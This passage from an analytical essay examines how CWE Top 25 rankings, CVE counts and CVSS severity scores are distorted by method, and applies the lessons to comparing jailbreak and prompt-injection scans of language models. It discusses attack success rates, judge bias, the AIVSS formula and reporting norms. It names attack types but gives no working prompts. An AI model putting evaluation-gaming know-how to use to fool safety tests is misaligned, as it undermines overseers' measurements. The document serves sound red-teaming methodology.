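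Frequency usually affects the score more than severity does, because counts range from one to several thousand while average severities tend to be much closer together. Suppose the rarest weakness has 1 record and the most common has 5,001. A weakness with 501 records and a severity factor of 0.5 scores 5, while a weakness with 101 records scores only 2, even with the highest possible severity.

Splitting a category raises its total weight in an average that counts each category equally. In the CWE Top 25, however, splitting divides the category's records among the parts, so each part ranks lower than the whole did, and a common problem can drop off the list.

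### The 2025 change of method

Before 2025, MITRE "normalised" the mappings to the simplified, 130-weakness view of CWE that the NVD uses for its own mappings. If a record mapped to a weakness outside the view, MITRE moved the mapping up to the nearest ancestor inside it, or dropped the mapping if there was no such ancestor. The 2025 list, drawn from 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025, used the mappings without moving them up.

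CWE-269 had 219 records in 2025. Including its children's records would have raised the count to 633, and would have nearly tripled its score if the average severity had stayed the same. It fell from 15th place to 29th, and MITRE thinks it would probably have stayed in the Top 25 under the old method. One of its children, incorrect privilege assignment, ranked 26th.

The table draws on MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* and the next 15 places, listed in *2025 “On the Cusp”*. It includes every weakness that entered or left the Top 25 and the largest moves within it. Seven of the 40 weaknesses had no rank in 2024. The last column leaves out those seven and renumbers the rest to show how far each moved relative to the others ranked in 2024.

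| Weakness | Change | 2024 rank | 2025 rank | 2025 rank without newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper authentication (CWE-287) | Left | 14 | 31 | 25 |
| Improper privilege management (CWE-269) | Left | 15 | 29 | 23 |
| Memory buffer errors (CWE-119) | Left | 20 | 39 | 32 |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | Left | 22 | 35 | 28 |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | Left | 23 | 30 | 24 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | Left | 24 | 32 | 26 |
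| Classic buffer overflow (CWE-120) | Entered | None | 11 | |
| Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) | Entered | None | 14 | |
| Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | Entered | None | 16 | |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | Entered | None | 19 | |
| Authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639) | Entered | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Resource allocation without limits (CWE-770) | Entered | 26 | 25 | 21 |
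| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | Up | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | Up | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | Up | 25 | 21 | 17 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | Down | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | Down | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | Down | 13 | 23 | 19 |
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | Down | 17 | 20 | 16 |
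| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | Down | 19 | 22 | 18 |

Four of the six new entries could not have appeared under the old method, however common those weaknesses were. Three are specific kinds of buffer overflow, whose records the old method would have counted under broader weaknesses. The fourth, improper access control, is a pillar, meaning it has no ancestors, so the old method would have discarded its 508 mappings.

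The method also explains much of the movement out of the list. According to MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp" Weaknesses Insights*, some parents probably dropped out because their children were now ranked separately and took records from them. MITRE excludes integer overflow and server-side request forgery from that explanation, but nearly all of their fall came from newcomers pushing existing entries down. Without the newcomers, integer overflow would have fallen one place and server-side request forgery would have risen one.

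Improper authentication and improper privilege management would also have stayed in the top 25 without the newcomers, even though they had lost their children's records. We can't tell whether the old method would have kept the other three entries that dropped out, because MITRE gives a rolled-up count only for CWE-269.

Out-of-bounds write probably lost records too, since stack-based and heap-based overflows are among its child categories in CWE. Its fall from second to fifth is therefore weak evidence that programmers are making this mistake less often.

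The rises more likely reflect a change in the records themselves. Ending the roll-up could remove records from a weakness in the simplified view but could not add any. Missing authorization and null pointer dereference must have risen because they gained records for some other reason or because the weaknesses ranked above them lost some. But more records don't necessarily mean more mistakes. The dataset was 23% larger than the year before, and MITRE says a CNA with many records and unusual mapping habits could have shifted the counts. MITRE left a breakdown by CNA for later work.

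One CNA often mapped a record to both a specific weakness and that weakness's parent, and the ranking formula counts every mapping. MITRE noticed that this was inflating the broad categories and removed the parent whenever this CNA had also listed the child. Scanners that attach two labels to one test create the same double counting.

Mapping practice also seems to have improved. The share of the Top 25's mappings that went to "Discouraged" entries fell from 10.2% in 2024 to 5.4% in 2025, and MITRE found a reduction even when it applied the old roll-up to the new data.

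News coverage mostly missed the change of method. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* presented the update as reflecting changes in the threat landscape. DIGIT, a technology news site, attributed the departures of CWE-269, CWE-190 and CWE-287 to "shifts in industry focus and mitigation efforts". Those three are the ones that return to the top 25 in the table's last column.

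MITRE had not announced a 2026 list by late November 2026. That isn't unusually late, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA's notice of the previous list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), is dated 11 December. The categories have changed again since that list. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), CWE 5.0, released in October, has 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new, and adds a formal way to record that two weaknesses overlap. The next list will probably also draw on far more records, since Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

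### The 2024 list and the list of exploited weaknesses

MITRE also changed its method for the 2024 ranking. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* reports that only three weaknesses kept their rank from 2023 and links many of the changes to the new method.

In 2023, MITRE's team examined 7,466 records with suspect or vague mappings and corrected them where necessary. In 2024, it asked the CNAs to review their own records instead, and they re-analysed only 27%. As a result, some records stayed mapped to broad weaknesses when MITRE would previously have moved them to more specific ones. MITRE says those broad weaknesses would otherwise probably have ranked lower and might have missed the Top 25.

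MITRE also stopped looking for chains, in which one weakness leads to another, as when a program fails to check a number and the number then overflows. MITRE's *2023 CWE Top 25 Methodology* counted both weaknesses in a chain as if the record had listed them separately. Few CNAs analyse chains, so the 2024 data probably contained fewer of them. MITRE suggests that this is a major reason improper input validation and integer overflow moved down.

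The 2024 list also covered a shorter period. It used 31,770 records from twelve months, while the 2023 list used 43,996 from two calendar years, according to Help Net Security's *CWE top 25 most dangerous software weaknesses*. Many of the 2024 records also lacked a mapping from the NVD, and the count for out-of-bounds write fell by more than 2,000. If missing mappings were spread evenly across weaknesses, they would lower the counts without changing the ranking. MITRE thought this was likely but wasn't sure.

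Comparing a weakness's rank in the 2023 and 2025 lists therefore means comparing across two changes of method. Readers can begin to separate the effects of these changes from real trends only because MITRE documented both.

A much smaller ranking applies the same formula to records in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* explains that MITRE limited the 2025 edition to ten places because it had only 182 records. Below tenth place, one record more or less can change a rank. The weakness in 11th place had four records, and if exploited flaws turn up independently, a count of four has a standard error of about two.

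This list differs considerably from the Top 25. Operating-system command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run commands on the computer, is first among exploited weaknesses and ninth in the Top 25. Missing authentication is fourth on this list and 21st in the Top 25, according to MITRE. Cross-site request forgery, which tricks a user's browser into sending unwanted requests, is third in the Top 25 but had no records in the KEV catalogue. The Top 25 reflects what people report most often, whereas this list counts what attackers use. Both lists used unrolled mappings in 2025, so rolling up can't explain the gap.

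### Comparing products by their CVE counts

Ranking products is harder than ranking weaknesses. Two people who maintained vulnerability databases warned against it in 2013. Steve Christey worked at MITRE and Brian Martin at the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB), which recorded many flaws that CVE did not. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, describe four biases:

- Selection bias comes from which products researchers examine, which kinds of flaw they look for, and which announcements a database monitors.
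- Publication bias comes from how much of what they find reaches the public.
- Abstraction bias comes from what counts as one vulnerability. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier, and another may give them ten.
- Measurement bias comes from mistakes in verifying, describing or scoring a flaw.

They regard abstraction as the most common source of trouble in vulnerability statistics, because people who analyse the data rarely understand it.

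Christey and Martin give examples of one or two researchers creating an apparent trend. In August 2008, one researcher with a simple search method caused a spike in reports of symlink flaws, in which an attacker abuses a file that points to another file. From 2012, two researchers greatly increased the count for one product. Christey and Martin also expected misleading articles about industrial control systems, because a prominent researcher had stopped publishing his findings and begun keeping them for his business. A resulting drop in the count would not show that the systems had become safer.

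Even the total for a single year depends on the database. Dark Reading (2013) collected figures for 2012 that ranged from 5,281, in a report using CVE data, to 9,184 in OSVDB. Stefan Frei, who wrote one of the criticized reports, replied that trends should still be valid as long as the data source stays the same. That defence is reasonable when a database's contributors behave consistently from year to year, but it doesn't apply to the symlink spike, which occurred within a single source.

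### One Windows or seven

Operating-system rankings for 2014 are a clear case of abstraction bias. *Most vulnerable OSes and applications in 2014* (Florian, 2015), by a product manager at the security company GFI, ranks operating systems by the number of vulnerabilities recorded in the NVD. Apple's OS X and iOS came first and second, followed by the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Microsoft was "no longer in the top 3".

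Each version of Windows had its own entry, while all versions of OS X shared one. The Hacker News (2015) reported 38 vulnerabilities for Windows Server 2008, the highest Windows entry, and 36 each for Windows 7, 8 and 8.1. TechRadar's *Shellshock and Heartbleed helped fuel rise in security vulnerabilities in 2014* used the same data but added seven Windows versions together, which put Windows first. Many of the flaws affected several versions, so this total counted them more than once. Florian later gave a figure of 68 for Windows, counting each shared flaw once, according to ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity (2015).

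| How Windows is counted | Windows | OS X | iOS | Linux kernel | Place of Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each version separately | 38 at most | 147 | 127 | 119 | Fourth |
| Seven versions added up | 248 | 147 | 127 | 119 | First |
| Each flaw once | 68 | 147 | 127 | 119 | Fourth |

The last row is the fairest of the three because it treats Windows the way the other rows treat OS X. Its order still matches Florian's, but OS X has just over twice as many flaws as Windows, rather than almost four times as many.

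The figures still don't show that OS X was less secure. The tally listed only six vulnerabilities for Android, against 127 for iOS. Android runs on the Linux kernel, and as WeLiveSecurity points out, nobody had worked out how many of the kernel's 119 flaws also applied to Android. The tally also didn't cover how quickly companies fixed the flaws or whether anyone had exploited them.

The same thing happened the following year, when VentureBeat (2015) reported 384 vulnerabilities for OS X and 375 for iOS, again with Windows divided by version. Neowin's *2015* put Windows at roughly 150. According to Slashdot's *Windows, OS X, and iOS Top 2015's List of Software*, adding the Windows entries together gives over 1,000, including many duplicates. When VentureBeat grouped the top 50 products by company, Apple dropped from first to third, behind Microsoft and Adobe, although the underlying vulnerabilities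 were the same.

### How the issuer's rules change the total

The rules of the body that assigns CVE numbers can matter even more than how an analyst groups them. The Linux kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 13 February 2024. Until then, its developers had held that a security flaw is just another bug and needs no special label. According to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), a team of three or four senior engineers now reviews every change that goes into a stable release and votes on whether it deserves a CVE number. The criterion is broad enough to include a fix for any weakness or "unexpected result", and the team doesn't assign a severity.

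The kernel had 119 recorded vulnerabilities in all of 2014. In May 2024, the team issued more than 1,100 CVE numbers, according to TuxCare's *3 Months of Kernel CVEs* (2024). TuxCare, which sells security patches for Linux, complained that most of them were for trivial bugs. But the kernel team can't know every way in which people use the kernel, so it can't safely assume that a bug is harmless to all of them. Both positions are reasonable, and neither attributes the increase to a sudden decline in the kernel's security.

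*Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) reports that the project had assigned 19,202 CVE numbers by 26 November 2026. Some went to fixes made years earlier, so the totals for past years have also risen. The project assigns a number only once a fix exists, so its count measures how many flaws people have repaired, not how many they have introduced. A project that neglected its bugs would have a lower count.

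A second increase followed in 2026, under the same broad rule. A Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), gives an average of about 500 numbered fixes per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. In July the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days. The increase probably happened because people had begun searching the code with AI tools, an explanation that SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) also mentions. This is large-scale selection bias, and it weakens Frei's defence, because the search effort changed while the data source and its rules stayed the same.

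Other projects combine flaws that the kernel team would number separately. OpenNET (2026), a Russian open-source news site, published counts for the first half of 2026 in which Linux had 2,309 CVEs and the Firefox browser had 255. But one Firefox CVE covered 155 separate bugs and another covered 110. If each of those bugs had its own CVE, Firefox's total would be at least 518 (the 265 bugs plus the other 253 CVEs). Windows still appears by version in this list. Windows 10 version 1607 has 284 CVEs, which is more than Firefox's published total but well below its recalculated one.

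### How far the comparison with model scanning goes

Model scanners share several of these problems with CVE and CWE data. Both classify failures in a hierarchy, and a rule about which level to use can change a category's rank. Both also have records with more than one label, and in both fields some areas are searched harder than others. A scanner with 17 probes for one kind of jailbreak and one for another will usually find more failures of the first kind, much as the researcher who looked for symlink flaws found more of those.

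The number of findings in a scan also depends on what counts as one finding. If 40 rewordings of one jailbreak all work, they count as 40 findings under one rule and one finding under another. Similarly, one Firefox CVE record can cover 155 bugs.

The large difference is that a CVE count has no denominator. Ignoring mistaken reports, the number of CVEs for product p is roughly

C(p) = B(p) · d(p) · r(p) · k(p),

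where B is the number of flaws in the product, d is the share that somebody finds, r is the share of those that reach the database, and k is the average number of CVE numbers per recorded flaw. Selection, publication and abstraction bias affect d, r and k. Only C is public. If two products each contain 1,000 flaws, and researchers find 40% of the flaws in one and 10% in the other, their counts will be 400 and 100 when everything else is equal. Nobody can divide by the amount of searching, because nobody recorded it.

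A scan records how much testing was done. The tool logs that it sent 802 jailbreak prompts to each model and how many succeeded, so it can report a rate, and both models get the same amount of testing. The log includes passes as well as failures, whereas a CVE database has no entries for code that researchers examined and found to be sound.

This advantage is easy to lose. A report that lists 14 vulnerabilities in one model and 9 in another, without giving the number of tests, has the same weakness as a CVE count. A red-teaming exercise has this weakness too if people keep attacking whichever model looks like the most promising target. Promptfoo's system score also behaves partly like a count, because it adds points for each additional serious vulnerability.

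A high CVE count may belong to a careful project that looks for its own flaws and reports all of them. Scans don't have this ambiguity when two models have faced the same valid tests, because a higher attack success rate can't then result from more diligent searching or reporting.

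## Evidence from CVSS severity scores

A plain failure rate counts a rude joke the same as a working bomb recipe, and evaluators usually fix this by weighting each failure by its severity. Software security has used such weights for about twenty years. The CWE Top 25 multiplies frequency by average CVSS severity, and Promptfoo's risk score is also based partly on CVSS. Researchers have studied how CVSS scores are produced and how well raters agree on them, and much of what they found also applies to severity scales for AI failures.

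### From eight judgments to one number

In CVSS version 3.1, a rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a "base score" from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit association of security teams that maintains CVSS, publishes the formula. The table gives the values the formula uses for each answer, as listed in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

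| Question | Answers and values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): how close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 for low and 0.50 for high if the scope is changed) |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope: can the damage cross a security boundary? | Unchanged or changed (this selects the formula) |
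| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), one question each | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The formula first calculates two intermediate values:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If the scope is unchanged, impact is 6.42 × ISS, and the base score is impact plus exploitability. If the scope is changed, the impact is

7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

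and the base score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability. The result is rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 4.0 count as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical.

A flaw in a Cisco management program lets someone with an administrator's login read, change or delete data by sending malicious database commands. The NVD rated it as a network attack with low complexity, high privileges required, no user interaction, unchanged scope, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings give an impact subscore of 5.87 and an exploitability subscore of 1.23. Their sum before rounding is 7.11, which CVSS rounds up to 7.2, or High.

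If another rater changes only one of the eight answers, deciding that the damage crosses a security boundary, exploitability rises to 2.29 because the value for high privileges goes from 0.27 to 0.50. Impact rises to 6.05. Multiplying the sum of the two by 1.08 gives 9.001, which rounds up to 9.1 and makes the flaw Critical.

Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaces the scope question with separate questions about damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. It also replaces the formula with a lookup table that maps a rater's answers to a score. According to FIRST (2023), the developers grouped about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets, then used experts' comparisons to rank the sets by severity.

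The sets come from six groupings of the questions. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the grouping for attack vector, privileges and user interaction. A flaw gets the top level if an attacker can exploit it over a network with no privileges and no help from a user. It gets the middle level if only one or two of those three conditions hold and the attack doesn't require physical access. The Cisco flaw would be in the middle level, and would stay there if an attacker needed only an ordinary user's login.

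### How often raters disagree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each from a set of eight. About 60% chose unchanged scope for the Cisco flaw and 40% chose changed, so working professionals disagree on the choice that raises its score from 7.2 to 9.1.

The split was similar for all five flaws whose scope the study examined, regardless of which answer the official guidance supported. Agreement was between 0.04 and 0.08 on a scale where anything up to 0.20 counts as very poor. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

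Raters also disagreed about two flaws that an attacker can exploit with a malicious PDF file. The official answers differ only in the attack vector, which is local for Adobe Acrobat and network for Google Chrome, so the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8 and the Chrome flaw 8.8. About 40% of raters chose network for Acrobat, and 30% chose local for Chrome. Anyone who did both, and otherwise gave the official answers, would have scored the Acrobat flaw higher than the Chrome one.

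Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 were in a different severity band, 27 higher and 24 lower. The group hadn't become noticeably stricter or more lenient, so most of the change looks like noise.

These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts had called contentious, and raters saw only short descriptions. But years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on disagreement. One participant admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score.

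In an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, 384 outside raters each scored ten flaws under CVSS version 2, and 38% of their evaluations differed in severity from the NVD's. Neither survey gives separate results for software vendors, who know their own products better than the NVD does but also have a reason to prefer low scores.

### Can the scores be treated as quantities?

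Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon object that the CVSS formula treats ordered categories as quantities, a problem that would remain even if raters agreed perfectly. "High" complexity is worse for an attacker than "low", but nothing shows that 0.44 and 0.77 are the right values. Assigning numbers also determines how much unrelated factors, such as confidentiality and attack complexity, count relative to each other. Spring and colleagues compare this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". They also complain that FIRST never justified the formula. Other critics have asked why it needs a term raised to the fifteenth power.

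The constants in version 2 had a similarly loose basis. *Measuring vs. Modeling* (Geer and Roytman, 2013) quotes a message from one of its drafters, who had adjusted the equation by trial and error and thought two of the resulting scores, 9.21 and 9.54, were "still too close together".

For version 3 of CVSS, the maintainers sorted a set of real flaws into five severity levels and hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced those judgments. No equation fitted exactly, so the specification allows scores to fall outside their intended range by up to 0.5 points.

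Mell and colleagues, including Spring and several of the maintainers, then tested how well the equation represents the maintainers' views. Twelve experts compared 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD, and a voting procedure merged their judgments into one ranking. The published scores differed from the nearest set of scores consistent with that ranking by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 points at most. Only one of the 66 combinations fell in the wrong severity band.

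This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinions for common flaws. It doesn't test the other 2,430 combinations that have some impact, or whether the opinions are right. Mell and colleagues also concede that the arithmetic is "invalid in most cases", and defend it only for ranking flaws. On that defence, the scores can show that a 9 is worse than a 6, but not that it is one and a half times as bad.

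Another common defence is that critics expect CVSS to do a job it wasn't designed for. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told CyberScoop that most complaints come from treating it as a complete solution. FIRST says that a base score measures severity, not risk. In Geer and Roytman's data from 2013, a higher version 2 score didn't always mean a higher breach rate. Flaws scoring 10 were the most likely to have an observed breach, at 3.5%, but the rate was 1.2% for flaws scoring 5 and 0.07% for those scoring 7.

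Version 4.0 addresses part of Spring's objection, because its developers started with an ordering and then assigned numbers to it. It still produces a score with a decimal place, which makes the scores tempting to average. CERT/CC's own implementation of version 4.0 omits the numbers and reports only the severity band.

### Scoring attacks on language models

CVSS fits some attacks on AI systems well, such as a prompt injection that makes an agent leak a company's files. It fits jailbreaks badly because its three impact questions are about damage to computer systems. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, its own data and software may be unharmed. A strict rater would then answer "none" to all three questions, and the score would be 0.

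A rater could instead argue that the jailbreak damages the model's integrity. If anyone can carry it out over a network without privileges or help from a user, the score is 5.3 for a low loss of integrity and 7.5 for a high one. A jailbreak that produces a rude joke would get the same score by the same reasoning, since none of the eight questions is about what the text could help someone do.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested whether existing scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. The researchers collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI scored every attack under CVSS and three other systems. The researchers then averaged the three models' scores for each factor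 and reviewed the models' reasoning.

The scores varied little between attacks, especially on factors with a fixed list of answers, like those in CVSS. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that these scoring systems are poorly suited to such attacks. They may well be right, but averaging three raters' scores also reduces variation, and the models doing the rating may have given cautious, similar answers to everything.

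Their check on the method also offers little reassurance. The models' CVSS answers exactly matched the NVD's for seven of nine known software flaws. Under SSVC, which uses decision trees instead of a formula, they matched for only one. The NVD publishes its CVSS answers, so the models could have memorized some of them in training.

OWASP has designed a system for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

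Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F/10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, tool access and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default) and 0.5 if neither is known. M is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker tricks a highly autonomous agent into infecting internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and F is 9, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52, and the final score is 9.9. For any flaw in an agent with the same F, T and M, the formula simplifies to

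AIVSS = 8.73 + 0.127 × CVSS.

A flaw with a CVSS score of only 2.1 would therefore reach 9.0, which is also Critical. OWASP advises users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the system would hardly help this agent's owner decide what to fix first. The choice of M also has a large effect. With strong safeguards, M is 0.67 and no flaw can score above 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

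OWASP also warns users not to average AIVSS scores across findings, because the difference between 5 and 6 doesn't mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10. This advice is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with a formula that adds and multiplies CVSS scores. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*) and was still current in the middle of the year, according to *AI Security*, a guide by the security company Spektion. OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC for AI agents, to be used alongside the scores.

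### Two severity scales, two rankings

A severity-weighted comparison of models averages over failures of different severity, which OWASP warns against. If severity level j has v(j) points, its weight is v(j) divided by the total points, and model m's score is the weighted average of its failure rates f(m,j).

In this invented example, everyone agrees on the order of the four levels. One scale rises in even steps, and the other scores each level as twice as bad as the one below, the same ratio that garak uses between its top two tiers.

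| Severity | Model A fails | Model B fails | Even steps | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10% | 6% | 4 | 8 |
| High | 10% | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 10% | 15% | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 10% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted rate for A | | | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Weighted rate for B | | | 10.4% | 9.2% |

Model A looks safer if the severity levels are evenly spaced, but model B looks safer if each level is twice as bad as the one below. Both scales are defensible because the agreed order of the levels doesn't determine the size of the steps between them. If each level is r times as bad as the one below, B looks safer whenever r is above about 1.66.

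A single disputed rating can also reverse the models' ranking. If a rater moves the Medium category down to Low and keeps the even steps, B's rate falls to 9.9% and B ranks first. Raters in the repeat survey changed a flaw's severity band 43% of the time.

Some comparisons don't depend on the size of the steps. Number the levels from the most severe down, and let D(j) be the sum of A's failure rates minus B's over the top j levels. With K levels, and v(K+1) set to 0, the difference between the weighted totals is

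Σ v(j) · [f(A,j) − f(B,j)] = Σ [v(j) − v(j+1)] · D(j).

The brackets on the right are never negative if less severe levels get fewer points. So if D(j) is zero or negative at every level, A does at least as well as B on any scale that keeps the order. In the example, D is +4, +4, −1 and −11 percentage points, so which model does better depends on the scale. If B failed 10% of the critical tests instead of 6%, D would be 0, 0, −5 and −15, and A would do better on both scales.

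This condition is easier to meet than dominance because a model can offset a worse result at one severity level with a better result at a more severe one. It requires only an agreed order of severity, and Mell and colleagues were not willing to defend more than that for CVSS.

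## Reporting norms that make comparisons robust

If reports gave the number of tests in each category and how many each model failed, readers could easily recompute scores under different weights and correct for many of the distortions described so far. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They warn that it is often impossible to repair a comparison afterwards unless the evaluator logged the results in fine detail.

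### Publishing the parts of a score

A report should give the number of tests and the number of failures for every leaf category and every model. Rates alone aren't enough, because if a model fails 10% of one category and 50% of another, its combined rate could be anything in between, depending on how many tests each category has.

The most useful format for reporting results is a file with one row per response. Each row would list the model, the judge, the verdict, the category labels, and ID numbers for the prompt and the template it came from. The file doesn't need to include the prompt text. With this file, a reader can merge categories, count a test only once even if it has two labels, or treat 40 rewordings of one jailbreak as a single attack.

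A report should give the name and edition of the taxonomy it uses, because the labels mean little without them. OWASP's LLM06 changed meaning between editions, and other taxonomies keep changing too. On 9 November, the US standards institute NIST (2026) released a draft edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a new index for attacks on AI agents. The report should also state its mapping rules, such as how it handles a test with two labels or none, and whether a failure in a narrow category also counts in the broader one above it. A change to one such rule in 2025 brought four new entries into the CWE Top 25.

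*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that their composite scores follow incompatible rules. Some weight everything equally, some weight by subject, and some give more weight to easier tests. One kind counts a result only if the model didn't cheat. Solanke gives examples of these incompatible rules but doesn't count how common they are, and proposes that every benchmark publish a registry of its metrics, judges and aggregation rules. A simpler start would be a column listing each category's implied weight, so that designers would at least have to notice an imbalance such as 22.9% for privacy and 1.0% for self-harm.

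Reporting both the pooled average and the equal-category average shows readers whether category sizes affect the ranking. The order of GPT-4o and LLaMA depends on which average is used, so anyone who saw both would know to look further.

None of this helps if the judge treats the models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model, which allows a correction. Rearranging their formula for the expected ASR gives

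α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),

where α is again the true success rate, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. In their example of two equally safe systems, the judge must have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one, and 76% and 16% on the other. The correction turns the measured rates of 60% and 46% back into 50% for both.

Brokman and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would disqualify a scanner from testing for a set of vulnerabilities if its judge fell below a required accuracy on them. Applied to a comparison of models, the rule would mean publishing the rate for a category where the judge falls short but leaving it out of the ranking.

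### Fixing the scheme in advance

An evaluator who chooses the scheme after seeing the results can often choose the winner. Suppose two models are equally safe overall, and each of five schemes is equally likely to favour either one. If the schemes were independent, the chance that at least one favoured a given model would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The chance is lower in practice because real schemes are applied to the same responses. The evaluator doesn't have to be dishonest for this to matter, because people tend to stop adjusting categories when the result looks right.

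Comparisons are more robust when evaluators write down the categories, weights, judge and success threshold before running the models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend this, and also ask evaluators to report every protocol they considered and why they chose the one they used. If the scheme has to change later, for example because half the prompts in a category turn out to be harmless, the evaluator can publish the scores under both the old and new schemes.

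### Uncertainty when prompts resemble each other

Standard errors should allow for prompts that are versions of the same attack. If each template supplies m prompts, and results from the same template have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a model fails 55% of 800 jailbreak prompts, 40 from each of 20 templates. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points. If results within a template have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard error is actually 8.0 points, the same as for 39 independent prompts.

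An analyst who doesn't know ρ can resample the templates by drawing 20 at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keeping all the prompts in each, and recomputing the difference between the two models. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies. Both models should get the same templates in each draw, because a template that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The method needs a reasonable number of templates, because a category with only one can't show how the model would do on others.

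The sources of uncertainty also depend on the claim. The randomness of the model's responses is the only source if the claim covers just the prompts in the test, but the choice of prompts also matters if it covers attacks of that kind in general. Similarly, NIST's February 2026 report AI 800-3 says the method has to match the kind of accuracy being estimated. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, which jointly estimate a level for each model and the spread of difficulty across test items. NIST tested them on results for 22 language models on three benchmarks, and they often gave more precise estimates than current methods. An analyst could add a term for the template to account for prompts that share one.

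### Testing a ranking against other weights

A report should claim that one model is safer than another only if the ranking holds under other reasonable category weights. The first check is for dominance, meaning that one model has a lower failure rate than the other in every category. In the 2024 garak results, LLaMA 3 8B has lower failure rates than Command R and Mistral Small in all four categories, as does GPT-4o compared with Mistral Small, so these three rankings hold under any positive weights. This check does not settle the other three pairs.

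For an undecided pair, we can calculate the share of all possible weightings that favour each model. GPT-4o's rate minus LLaMA's is +16 points for jailbreaks, +14 for gradient-based attacks, +19.2 for code generation and −10 for context and continuation. GPT-4o has the better score when

10 · w(context) > 16 · w(jailbreak) + 14 · w(gradient) + 19.2 · w(code).

Any four category weights that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. At each corner, one category has all the weight. GPT-4o leads only near the context corner, and the points where the models tie form a flat surface that cuts this corner off.

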